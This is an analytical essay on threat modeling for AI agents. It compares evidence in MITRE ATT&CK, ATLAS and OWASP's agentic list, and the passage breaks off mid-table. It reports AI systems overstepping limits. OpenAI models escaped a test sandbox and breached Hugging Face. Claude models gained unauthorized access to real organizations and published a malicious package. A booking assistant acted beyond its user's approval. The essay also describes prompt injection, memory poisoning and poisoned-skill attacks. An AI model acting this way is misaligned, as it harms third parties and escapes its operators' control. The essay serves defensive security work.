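# Grounding AI Agent Threat Models in Observed Attacker Behavior

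## What is a threat model, and what changes when the system is an AI agent?

A threat model describes what a defender wants to protect, who might attack it, which entry points an attacker could use, and what abilities the defender assumes the attacker has. Engineers usually write one while designing a system, when it is still easy to change. An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a shell (a computer's command line) or email. Companies now give agents access to their source code, mailboxes and cloud accounts, so these agents need threat models too.

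Most threat models for AI agents are based on laboratory demonstrations and expert opinion. Conventional security relies more on records of what intruders did, and its best-known catalog of attacks, MITRE ATT&CK, comes mainly from reports of real intrusions. Comparing the two approaches requires separate terms for a flaw, an experiment and a break-in, because writers on agent security often use one word for all three.

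### The parts of a threat model

NIST, the US standards institute, defines *threat modeling* in its glossary as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and defense sides of a system. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* defines it more loosely, as four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what to do about it, and whether the work was good enough. Neither definition specifies what a threat model should contain, but practitioners largely agree on the parts.

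A threat model first lists the assets. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines an asset as something of value in a system that needs protection, which includes customer trust as well as passwords and medical images. The threat model then describes the adversary, including the access and abilities the defender assumes the adversary has. NIST (2025) sorts attacks on generative AI by what the attacker wants and what the attacker must control to get it: the training data, the model, the queries sent to it, or the outside material it reads while running.

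An entry point is where an attacker first gains influence over the system. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security guidance, pairs entry points with trust levels, the access rights that an application grants to outsiders. A trust boundary separates areas that deserve different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a company's private network. Microsoft notes that the system may need to check or block data that crosses a trust boundary.

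Assumptions about the adversary deserve as much care as the diagram. *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko and Farrell, 2020) describes the model that the internet's main standards body adopted in 2003, which assumed that the attacker had nearly full control of the channel between two computers but that nobody had compromised the computers themselves. Such assumptions determine which attacks a designer works on and which are out of scope. Microsoft lists the belief that open-source components contain no malicious code among the assumptions a team should challenge, and it recommends studying past incidents as one way to test them.

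The result is a list of threats. In Microsoft's guidance, a well-written threat includes the actor, the preconditions, the actor's actions, and the consequences for assets and users.

### An example: a coding agent

Suppose a software company runs a coding agent, and a developer tells it in ordinary language to fix a bug and put the corrected program on a test server. The agent reads the company's code repository, including bug reports customers have filed. It searches the web for documentation and installs packages (ready-made software) from public registries. It runs shell commands and holds a credential, a secret key that gives access to part of the company's cloud account. The developer looks at the result, but nobody approves the individual steps.

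The company is invented, but nothing about its setup is unusual. Its assets are the source code, the key and whatever the key opens, and the integrity of the software it ships to customers. The entry points are harder to identify, because several of them would not count as entry points in an ordinary program.

### What the agent adds

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists the components of an agent as a language model, tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. It warns that each component gives an attacker another target.

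The model comes first because it reads text that strangers wrote. Everything it works from, such as the developer's request, the company's rules, a customer's bug report or a web page, arrives as one body of text called its context. The model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from other content in that text. Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the same box as any user. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it in something the model will later read while handling an innocent person's request. The agencies give the example of a phishing email aimed at the agent that monitors the mailbox, which induces the agent to download malware.

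NIST lists direct and indirect attacks separately because direct attacks require access to the agent's input, while indirect ones require control over some resource the agent consults. This difference affects which adversaries a threat model should include. For the coding agent, a direct attacker is somebody who can already give it tasks, such as a disgruntled employee, while an indirect attacker could be anyone able to publish a web page or file a bug report.

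An agent's tools act on the text the model produces, and they also return text to the model. The agencies point out that the returned text can contain practically arbitrary instructions. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tool servers, and each server describes its tools in plain language. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026), a security consultant's account of reviewing such systems, counts those descriptions among the inputs an attacker can use. The agencies add that agents pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. A description can therefore influence an agent before the agent uses the tool.

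If an attacker gets a false note into the memory an agent keeps between sessions, the note affects tasks that begin long after the attacker has gone. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how to report attacks on agents, points out that EU law requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and that this minimum period could end before anyone notices a compromise planted gradually.

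Delegated credentials bring an older problem that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which someone with few rights gets a trusted program with many rights to act for them. The five governments' guidance gives the example of a procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits that access, alters contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did everything. An attacker can also steal the agent's credentials directly, which is easiest when a company never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them carelessly.

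Packages and plug-ins expose the agent to supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches its victims through software they trust. In March 2026, attackers compromised Axios, a widely used library. OpenAI was among the companies that had to respond, and according to a statement carried by NE Herald, it found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software. Human developers run the same risk whenever they install a package, but a coding agent chooses and installs packages by itself in the middle of a task, so the exact combination of components present when something goes wrong may never have been tested.

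Finally, an agent takes many steps without review. Ordinary threat modeling often checks a system one component at a time against a list such as STRIDE, whose six categories include false identity, tampering and information leaks. Schneider applies this method to an office assistant. The mailbox requires a login, the document search filters what it retrieves, access to the model is restricted, and the tools have permission checks. Every component passes, but an attack can still pass through all of them, from an email to a changed plan to a permitted tool call that sends data out, with each part working as designed. Schneider therefore traces whole paths and checks every session for what the developer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta. An agent has it when it can see private data, reads material from strangers and can send data out, as the coding agent does on an ordinary working day.

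Some of this criticism would apply to any complicated system. Microsoft itself warns that STRIDE cannot replace thinking like an attacker, and that attackers chain weaknesses together. Pustozerova and colleagues concede that the differences between agents and other AI systems are not strictly unique to agents, only much more pronounced in them. The five governments want organizations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks. That seems right for a stolen key or a poisoned package, which belong in the threat model of any developer's laptop. Prompt injection is the new threat, because it puts a trust boundary inside the model's interpretation of text, where the designer cannot enforce it.

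### Attacked agents, attackers' agents and agents nobody sent

News reports about "AI agent attacks" cover three situations with little in common. In the first, someone attacks an agent. For example, a coding agent reads a planted instruction and reveals its cloud key. In the second, an attacker uses an agent to break into another system, and the victim may not run any AI. In the third, an agent breaks into a system though no human told it to.

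A case from July 2026 shows how easily observers confuse them. On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). An intruder had entered through its data-processing pipeline, taken credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company concluded that an autonomous agent framework had run the whole campaign, which it said matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. It went to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, and Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The models had escaped the environment meant to isolate them during a test of hacking skill.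 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the episode as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed." Anyone who classified the case as criminal use of agents during those five days was wrong, even though Hugging Face had described the intruder's methods accurately.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The test prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case, a model published a malicious package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. For those affected, this was a supply-chain compromise like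 any other. Someone had also asked the model to carry out an attack, but on a fictional target.

Agents also act outside hacking tests in ways their users didn't request. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that reserved gym classes further ahead than the booking rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user wanted a place in a class but hadn't approved either step.

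For a threat model, these cases differ in who acts and where the defense has to go. A company defends against planted instructions by restricting what its coding agent may read and do. It defends against an intruder who uses an agent by strengthening its other systems, whether or not it owns an agent. When an agent breaks into systems without being told to, whoever runs the agent has to contain it. Pustozerova and colleagues make a similar distinction between security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, and safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. They group the OpenAI and Anthropic cases separately from attacks on agents.

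### Four levels of evidence

Threats also differ in how strong the evidence for them is. For example, a web page could contain hidden instructions that make the coding agent hand over its cloud key. The table lists what someone would need to show at each evidence level for this threat.

| Evidence level | What the record contains |
|---|---|
| Described | An explanation of how the attack could work |
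| Demonstrated | Researchers carried it out, on a test system or a real product, without a real victim |
| Attempted | Real attackers planted such a page, but nobody has confirmed that an agent gave up a key |
| Successful | A real company's agent gave up its key |

These levels measure the evidence for a threat, not its severity, so a threat that only researchers have carried out may still be the most severe one on the list.

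People most often overrate the evidence when they see a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CVE is a public scheme that gives each known software flaw an identifier so that everyone can track and repair the same flaw. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's assistant Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. Schneider calls it critical and "zero-click", meaning that the victim would not have had to do anything. The number establishes that the flaw existed, but not that an intruder ever used it or that anyone lost data. Without a record of either, EchoLeak is a demonstrated threat and a vulnerability, but not an incident, which requires a compromised system or actual harm. Similarly, the duty to report serious incidents under the EU's AI Act depends on harm, so Pustozerova and colleagues place EchoLeak and similar flaws outside it unless harm follows.

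An incident can also begin before any public list of vulnerabilities could have warned of it. OpenAI's models, for example, got into Hugging Face partly through previously unknown flaws. The intrusion counts as successful by the table's standard because it had a real victim. Since no criminal chose the techniques, it is good evidence that they work but much weaker evidence about which techniques criminals choose.

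Some writers count near misses as AI incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues plot the growth of incidents using figures from an OECD monitor that tracks hazards as well as events, so its total is larger than the number of systems that anyone broke into. They judge that research on attacking AI and AI agents is extensive but that documented operational incidents are still relatively few.

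## Why tie a threat model to attackers who have been observed?

Defenders can always list more threats than they have time to prepare for. Conventional security deals with this partly through threat intelligence, which includes studying intrusions. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) defines threat intelligence as collecting, analyzing and sharing information about threats so that organizations can anticipate attacks and respond to them. Lockheed Martin introduced an early framework, the Cyber Kill Chain, in 2011. It describes the sequence of an intrusion from first contact to completed mission, as Portland State University's *Adversary Models* explains. MITRE ATT&CK adds detail about what the intruder does at each stage, which the Kill Chain does not specify.

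### How ATT&CK began

MITRE, a US nonprofit that does research for the government, built ATT&CK for its own experiments. In 2010 it turned part of its working corporate network into a test environment called FMX. The researchers assumed that an intruder had already got in and tried to find ways to detect the intruder sooner. One team imitated known attacker groups while another searched the monitoring data for traces of the first team's activity. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues write in *MITRE ATT&CK* (2018) that the main measure of success was how well the defenders detected documented adversary behavior, so both teams needed a common list of that behavior.

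MITRE drew up the first version of ATT&CK in September 2013, for Windows networks, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. Later versions added other operating systems, phones, cloud services and industrial equipment. In the October 2026 release, the part for company networks has 227 techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal, and a technique is a means of reaching it. For example, an intruder who wants more passwords (the tactic) may copy them from the operating system (the technique). Many techniques are divided into sub-techniques. Technique entries also list procedures, which are the specific ways known groups or malicious programs have carried out the technique, and cite the reports.

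Strom and colleagues deliberately chose to describe attacks at the level of techniques. Broad schemes such as STRIDE don't specify which actions a defender should watch for. A database of software flaws describes each flaw precisely but gives little indication of when an attacker would use it. A technique is specific enough for a defender to match it with a log to collect or a setting to change.

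### What evidence admits a technique

The 2020 revision of the ATT&CK paper distinguishes four grades of evidence that attackers use a technique. The best is a public report of its use. The second is a non-public report of use, provided that the technique is publicly known. The third grade covers behavior that attackers probably use but that few people report. The fourth covers techniques that no intelligence shows attackers using, such as a new method that a red team (specialists who attack a system to test it) has just published. MITRE's editors used their discretion in deciding whether to add techniques from the last two grades, so the catalog could include a technique that nobody had seen a real intruder use.

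MITRE's current rule, on its *Contribute* page, is stricter. It excludes hypothetical techniques, proofs of concept that exist only in a laboratory, and behavior that only red teams have shown. A technique must therefore reach at least the attempted level of evidence introduced earlier. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* still says the catalog also draws on published research, because new techniques "often get used in the wild quickly." That page is probably older, since it describes ATT&CK as having two parts and omits the one for industrial systems, which dates from 2020.

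Neither version of the rule can correct for incidents that victims don't disclose. Strom and colleagues state that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and that there are fewer reports about Linux and Mac systems than about Windows. The catalog therefore covers only the attacker behavior that is publicly known.

A threat model based on observed attacks also lags behind what attackers are doing. Until 2019, ATT&CK's tactics mostly described intruders who wanted to steal information. That year, after a rise in targeted ransomware and disk-wiping incidents, MITRE added a tactic called Impact for attacks that destroy data or disrupt systems. A company that had planned only from the earlier catalog would have had no category for the ransomware already hitting its competitors.

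### From a list to an order of priority

ATT&CK records that attackers use a technique, but an entry alone doesn't show how often. The catalog can list a technique that one group tried once alongside one that intruders use every week. Strom and colleagues warn against treating the catalog as a checklist and call full coverage unrealistic, so defenders have to decide where to start.

Breach datasets show how often different kinds of attacks occur among recorded breaches. The telecommunications company Verizon developed a format called VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing, to describe breaches consistently, and uses it for its annual report on data breaches. VERIS records who acted, what they did, which assets they affected and what kind of damage followed. Because every case has the same fields, an analyst can count how many breaches involved stolen credentials, or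 compare hospitals with banks.

A team with thousands of unrepaired flaws can start with the much smaller number that attackers are known to have exploited. The US cyber agency CISA has listed such flaws in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog since 2021. A flaw qualifies if it has a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy. EchoLeak has a CVE number, but that alone would not qualify it. An accompanying directive ordered federal civilian agencies to fix the listed flaws by set deadlines.

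MITRE also tried to collect frequencies for ATT&CK's own techniques. *Gaining Greater Visibility into Cybersecurity Effectiveness* (2021), from the security company AttackIQ, announced Sightings, a project AttackIQ was sponsoring to track how often techniques appear in working networks and which ones appear together. Such counts need to separate what an observer saw from what the observer inferred. Under MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* instructions, a password-stealing program found on a machine, with no sign that it ever ran, counts as a sighting of the program, but it is only an inference that somebody tried to steal passwords with it.

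### The same complaint about AI security research

Research on attacking AI systems developed without such records. Much of it concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Many attacks create these inputs by computing gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the model's output, and then changing the input in the direction that most favors a wrong answer. Computing gradients directly requires the model's internal parameters, which a white-box attacker has. A black-box attacker lacks them and often works by sending the model many queries and studying its answers.

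Doubts about this work predate AI agents. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) described a "standard" threat model in the literature, under which a network counts as robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of altered test inputs. The paper found it unclear how that model applied to real deployments.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) came from a research seminar in July 2022, where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess." To look for evidence, the team of academics and practitioners first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. This alone is weak evidence, because the database covers harms of every kind, including a fatal self-driving car crash and a wrongful arrest, and Krawczyk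 and colleagues found that its optional fields, including the attacker's intent, are often empty.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* uses data from a security company's phishing detector, a deep-learning system in commercial use. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples, which human experts had to sort. The vast majority looked different from anything in the detector's training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found evasion methods known for decades. The paper's website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages.

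These samples include only pages on which the detector was uncertain, so they would miss any page that an attacker had optimized well enough to be classified as harmless with high confidence. A later study, *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), partly fills this gap with a manual analysis of 6,000 outright detection failures. It reported relatively simple strategies, such as leaving out the logo that a detector needs to recognize the brand, but also noted that attackers may build pages to target the detection models directly.

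Facebook's spam detection, a case described by Apruzzese and colleagues, suggests why attackers keep to simple methods. The system has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, so few events reach the bottom layer, where most of the deep learning happens. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so spammers can't easily learn from its responses. A spammer has to get past every layer, so fooling one model would achieve little.

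The other case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they couldn't inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last. The third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, and by that measure the winning attack took less. A criminal who values working time might have preferred the third-place team's attack because it was ready sooner.

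The study also reviewed the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 88 dealt with attacks on machine learning, and 78 of those considered only deep learning. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none of the cost measurements included human effort. The study's title is less cautious than its slides, one of which says of the title's claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

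### What access attackers were supposed to have

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) took the six attacks that researchers had studied most and asked companies, as potential victims, whether an outsider would have the access each attack requires. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI filled in the anonymous 43-question questionnaire, 201 of them completely. The researchers recruited them through personal contacts, social media and online communities, and about three quarters worked for companies with headquarters in North America or Europe.

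Poisoning and backdoor attacks change a model through its training data. Poisoning makes the model less accurate, while a backdoor makes it respond wrongly to a trigger the attacker chose. Evasion alters inputs so that a trained model gives wrong outputs, and model stealing copies a model by studying its outputs. The last two of the six, membership and attribute inference, extract facts about the training data. The table compares what surveys of the research literature found for the first four attacks with the answers Grosse and colleagues received. For poisoning, they used the share of training data from public sources to estimate how much an outsider could alter.

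| Attack | Access that research assumed | What practitioners reported |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 13 of 16 papers altered 10–30% of the training data | Fewer than 10.7% took that share from public sources; 30.3% took none |
| Backdoor | 20 of 32 papers altered 10–30% of the training data | 4.7% let outsiders reach both the training data and the model's inputs |
| White-box evasion | The model's parameters and its inputs | 4.1% gave outsiders both |
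| Black-box evasion | 8 of 11 papers needed 100–1,000 queries | 4.8% set their limit in that range |
| Model stealing | 25 of 40 papers needed 100–100,000 queries | 12.2% set their limit in that range |

In practice, access tended to be all or nothing. About a third of respondents let outsiders send queries and see the results, and a quarter gave no access to anything. 36.5% allowed no queries, roughly 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit.

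Grosse and colleagues conclude that all six threat models apply to some real systems, but that research often assumes the attacker has more access than is realistic. The second conclusion needs some care, because an attack that takes 500 queries also works wherever a company allows unlimited queries. They report that nearly 29% of the systems permitted at least 100. The survey also measured the access that companies grant on purpose, and an intruder with an employee's stolen password doesn't depend on that.

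Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) further trained someone else's model on their own data, a result that fits the conventional record well. An attacker who tampers with such a model before a company downloads it doesn't need access to the company's training data. For those companies, a supply-chain compromise was a more realistic route to a backdoor than the one most of the papers had studied.

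### Does the finding still hold in 2026?

Pustozerova and colleagues write that attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, credential theft and supply-chain compromise, which are cheaper and more reliable than sophisticated attacks optimized against a model. They add that nobody has yet used the optimized attacks on a large scale. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about systems that detect network intrusions, where a real attacker can't see the model's gradients and usually can't query the model.

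Both papers rely on earlier work for this claim, not new measurements. The network paper cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence that attackers use gradients, and Pustozerova and colleagues cite the same work along with Grosse and colleagues. Kathrin Grosse is also one of the 2026 agent paper's two lead authors. The repetition shows that specialists still hold the view, but the data behind it come from 2022 and 2023, before companies gave agents access to shells and mailboxes. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT.

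The finding also concerns a particular kind of attack, in which the attacker optimizes an input against a model. This takes expertise and either the model's parameters or many attempts, while prompt injection may need only a sentence in a customer's bug report. If attackers choose what is easy, the research on gradients gives no reason to expect them to ignore prompt injection, and it could even suggest that they will use it. Finding out whether they do requires records about agents.

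### The argument for letting evidence set priorities

Defenders have limited time and money. Attackers have limits too, and Apruzzese and colleagues assume that a real attacker picks the cheapest strategy that reaches the goal. Money spent defending against an expensive attack is then mostly wasted while a cheaper route to the same asset stays open. Outsiders rarely know an attacker's costs, but they can see which methods attackers repeatedly choose, which is evidence that those methods are cheap and reliable. Defenders should therefore start with methods that attackers have used. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a defense can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, since such attackers are more common.

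Suppose the company using the coding agent from the earlier example can make only one improvement this month. It could replace the agent's permanent cloud key with one that expires after an hour, or it could harden the model against text optimized by computer to mislead it. Thieves have stolen keys for years, so the argument supports replacing the key.

The weakest step is inferring attackers' future choices from their past ones. Attackers choose methods that are easy to use against the defenses they meet, so once a company blocks the easiest one, the next easiest matters more. A record of phishing shows that it worked against the defenses of its time, but not what the same attackers would do if it stopped working. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore want threat models to estimate the resources an attack requires, including human effort, which is more informative than a count of past cases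 when defenses change.

The frequency of an attack also doesn't measure the damage it does. Pustozerova and colleagues accept that optimized attacks are rare but still want defenders to prepare for them, because the potential impact is high and an agent's autonomy and abilities could increase it. A rare attack that destroys a company can deserve more attention than a common one that disrupts it for an afternoon. Potential damage therefore affects how much weight to give evidence of frequency, but a defender who ranks threats by expected harm still needs some estimate of how likely each one is.

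### The case for imagined attackers

Engineers have to choose a system's permissions, memory and approval steps before anyone can attack it. A new kind of agent has no incident record when it launches, and engineers can't tell from an empty record whether attackers have tried and failed, have no interest, or haven't yet had a target. If engineers waited for incidents, they would get their first evidence only after someone had been harmed.

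A first attack has no precedent, but some first attacks have had a published warning. Strom and colleagues explain that ATT&CK included methods from public red-team research because attackers had been known to adopt them. A demonstration can therefore be an early sign of what intruders will do, and MITRE's stricter rule loses some of that warning but keeps the record cleaner. Defenses built only against known attacks also tend to fail when somebody studies them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defenses against adversarial examples from a single conference, got around seven of them, and concluded that defenders must also consider attacks nobody has developed yet.

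However, researchers can keep imagining attacks indefinitely. The research that Apruzzese and Grosse criticize consisted of imagined attacks that worked, and researchers could go on refining them without asking who would pay for them or how an attacker would get the access. Both groups propose ways to make such work more useful, and neither asks researchers to stop. Someone who describes a new attack can state how much access, money and time it requires, so that a defender can compare it with attacks already on record. Instructions planted in a bug report would then rank near the top of the coding agent's threat list even before the first known victim, because anyone can file a bug report. An attack that needs the model's internal parameters would rank much lower if the company that built the model keeps them secret.

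## What evidence do the AI threat catalogs ask for?

A team writing a threat model for an agent can start from a published catalog of attacks on AI systems. The four main ones are MITRE ATLAS, the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, the Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO, and Microsoft's taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI. ATT&CK currently excludes techniques that only researchers have used, but none of these four catalogs has that rule. ATLAS includes research results but grades them. The other three are based mainly on expert judgment.

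### How a technique gets into ATLAS

MITRE modeled ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, on ATT&CK. The July 2026 release lists 16 tactics and about 100 techniques (MITRE, 2026). Fourteen tactics come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which covers how attackers gain access to query or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in model to practice on.

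According to a MITRE fact sheet (2023), ATLAS is based on observations of real attacks and on "realistic demonstrations" by AI red teams and security groups. Outsiders can propose techniques, defenses and case studies. Much of ATLAS's recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense began in 2024 with member companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that the project helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS now has monthly releases.

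In September 2025, MITRE began to record a "maturity" for each technique, which it defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. There are three grades:

| ATLAS maturity | What MITRE requires | Nearest evidence level in the earlier table |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | Demonstrated |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or demonstration on a realistic AI system | Demonstrated |
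| Realized | A real attacker used it in a real incident | Attempted or successful |

ATLAS therefore has no grade for a threat that somebody has only described. Its top grade also covers both failed and successful attacks, so a defender who wants to know whether anyone lost data has to read the case studies.

The grades measure what people have recorded, which can differ from how hard a technique is. For example, MITRE's ATLAS gives its lowest of three grades, Feasible, to reading journals and conference papers to learn how a target's models work, although anyone with library access could do it. Reading preprints (papers that authors post before peer review) is graded one level higher, although preprints are no easier to read. A low grade can mean that a technique is difficult, that it is new, or that it leaves no trace for investigators.

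### Incidents and exercises

MITRE labels each ATLAS case study as either an incident, which involves a malicious actor, or an exercise, in which researchers carry out the attack to show that it works. Summaries of ATLAS often omit this distinction. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a training site, describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, yet its opening example is an attack by Microsoft's red team on an internal Microsoft model. EC-Council, a certification body, likewise refers to 57 "real-world case studies".

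Published counts of the techniques also differ. EC-Council counts 170. CyberDefenders counts about 101 in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques, so the two sources are probably describing the same catalog. By either count, the catalog has grown since September 2025, when MITRE counted 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies.

A run of 13 consecutive case studies, which MITRE added between late December 2025 and the end of March 2026, shows how the labels work. In MITRE's data, five of them are incidents and eight are exercises. Three of the incidents are not attacks on agents. In two of these, attackers used an AI service as part of their malware, and in the third, somebody wrote malware containing a message meant to mislead AI-based malware scanners. The remaining ten cases concern agents, the tools agents use, or the frameworks that developers build them with:

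| Agent-related cases among the 13 | Number |
|---|---|
| Exercises | 8 |
| Incidents | 2 |

The two incidents are a malicious change to Amazon's coding assistant, which Amazon says failed to run because of a syntax error, and a counterfeit email tool that copied its users' messages to an attacker. By the evidence levels used earlier, the first was attempted and the second was successful. The other eight agent cases were not attacks, and only the email tool case has a known victim of a malicious attacker. These ten cases come from about three months of additions, which is too small a sample to establish the ratio for all of ATLAS.

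The two labels depend on who acted and why, and an exercise can still affect strangers. One of the eight concerned OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own devices. A researcher published a poisoned "skill", an add-on for the assistant, on a public registry, and 16 users downloaded and ran it within eight hours. The researcher used the access only to warn them, but the technique had worked on other people's machines, which is stronger evidence than a test on the researcher's own laptop.

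MITRE's wording is not always consistent. In February 2026 it published a rapid investigation of OpenClaw, covering the poisoned skill and three other cases. MITRE (2026) introduces them as "critical incidents", although its data labels all four as exercises. The same report proposes to use maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood", but the grades are too limited for that. Like an ATT&CK entry, a Realized grade shows that attackers have used a technique but not how often. The grade also applies to the technique in general rather than to a particular case. MITRE grades supply-chain compromise through AI software as Realized in its OpenClaw table because attackers have used it elsewhere, although the OpenClaw case was a researcher's demonstration.

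### The agent techniques

Most of ATLAS's early techniques concerned models, for example how to copy one or make it misclassify an image. MITRE added many of the agent techniques with Zenity, a company that sells security products for AI agents. The September 2025 release introduced seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, most of them about agents, and renamed "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Zenity describes five more techniques from the first update of 2026. The table shows some techniques from both updates, with the grades MITRE gave them in the OpenClaw report.

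| Technique | What the attacker does | Maturity, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants content in the agent's memory or in an ongoing conversation | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes the agent's settings, for instance to turn off a safety feature | Demonstrated |
| AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting | Uses the agent's tools to find passwords and keys in places such as shared documents | Demonstrated |
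| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Gets the agent to delete files or other data | Demonstrated |
| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Gets the agent to send data out, for instance by email | Realized |

In February 2026, then, MITRE knew of a real attacker for one of these five. The others had worked for researchers on realistic systems.

The techniques in the 2026 update started from different kinds of evidence. AI Service API, in which attackers hide their communications in ordinary traffic to an AI provider, came from an incident. Microsoft's investigators had found malware that received its commands through an OpenAI service. In AI Agent Clickbait, a web page lures an agent operating a browser into a harmful click or download. Zenity illustrates this threat with an example it labels hypothetical, about a company that uses such an agent to research suppliers. Zenity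 has a commercial interest in wider concern about agents, as do many of the companies that write about agent security. It also examines agents every day, which may be why it noticed these techniques early. The maturity grade lets a reader judge a technique without having to judge its contributor.

### OWASP's ten categories

OWASP's list is much broader. Its GenAI Security Project published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on December 10, 2025, as a companion to its list for applications built on language models. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) reports that the list took more than a year to develop and drew on contributions from over 100 researchers, practitioners, user organizations and technology companies. A review board with members from NIST, the European Commission, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere then evaluated the list.

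The ten categories are:

1. **Agent goal hijack:** an attacker changes what the agent is trying to achieve, often with planted instructions.
2. **Tool misuse and exploitation:** the agent uses a tool it is allowed to use, but in a harmful way.
3. **Identity and privilege abuse:** an attacker exploits the agent's credentials or the rights that somebody delegated to it.
4. **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities:** a tool, plug-in, model or other outside component is malicious or altered.
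5. **Unexpected code execution:** the agent runs code that nobody intended it to run.
6. **Memory and context poisoning:** false or malicious information in the agent's memory distorts later work.
7. **Insecure inter-agent communication:** an attacker forges, alters or intercepts messages between agents.
8. **Cascading failures:** one fault spreads through connected agents and systems.
9. **Human-agent trust exploitation:** a person approves something harmful because the agent seemed trustworthy.
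10. **Rogue agents:** an agent departs from its purpose while still appearing to do its job.

In the announcement, John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the work, called the guidance "grounded in real-world attacks and mitigations". But the announcement doesn't specify how much evidence a category needed, or grade the categories as MITRE grades techniques. Contributors and reviewers decide by agreement which categories to include. Their agreement is useful evidence of what worries people who work with these systems, and it may be the best evidence available for a technology this new. Tal Skverer, head of research at the security company Astrix, welcomed the list but noted that deployed agents were "still in their early stages".

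Broad categories make any evidence requirement easier to meet. A defender can look for a specific technique in a log, but "cascading failures" could cover almost any accident in which one system's error reached another. One attack can also support several categories. If planted text makes a coding agent send its cloud key to a stranger, the case illustrates goal hijack, tool misuse and privilege abuse. A reader who finds an example under each heading might think there had been three separate attacks.

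### From plausible threats to advisories

OWASP's other publication on the subject, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, shows how quickly the available evidence has changed. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while version 2.01, which OWASP published in June 2026, cites CVEs, vendor advisories (developers' announcements of flaws) and breach reports for nearly every risk category. Version 2.01 also links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in the agentic list.

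Much of the new material concerns coding agents, which make up 28 of the 53 agent projects that OWASP tracks. The five projects with the most advisories are:

| Project | Type | Security advisories |
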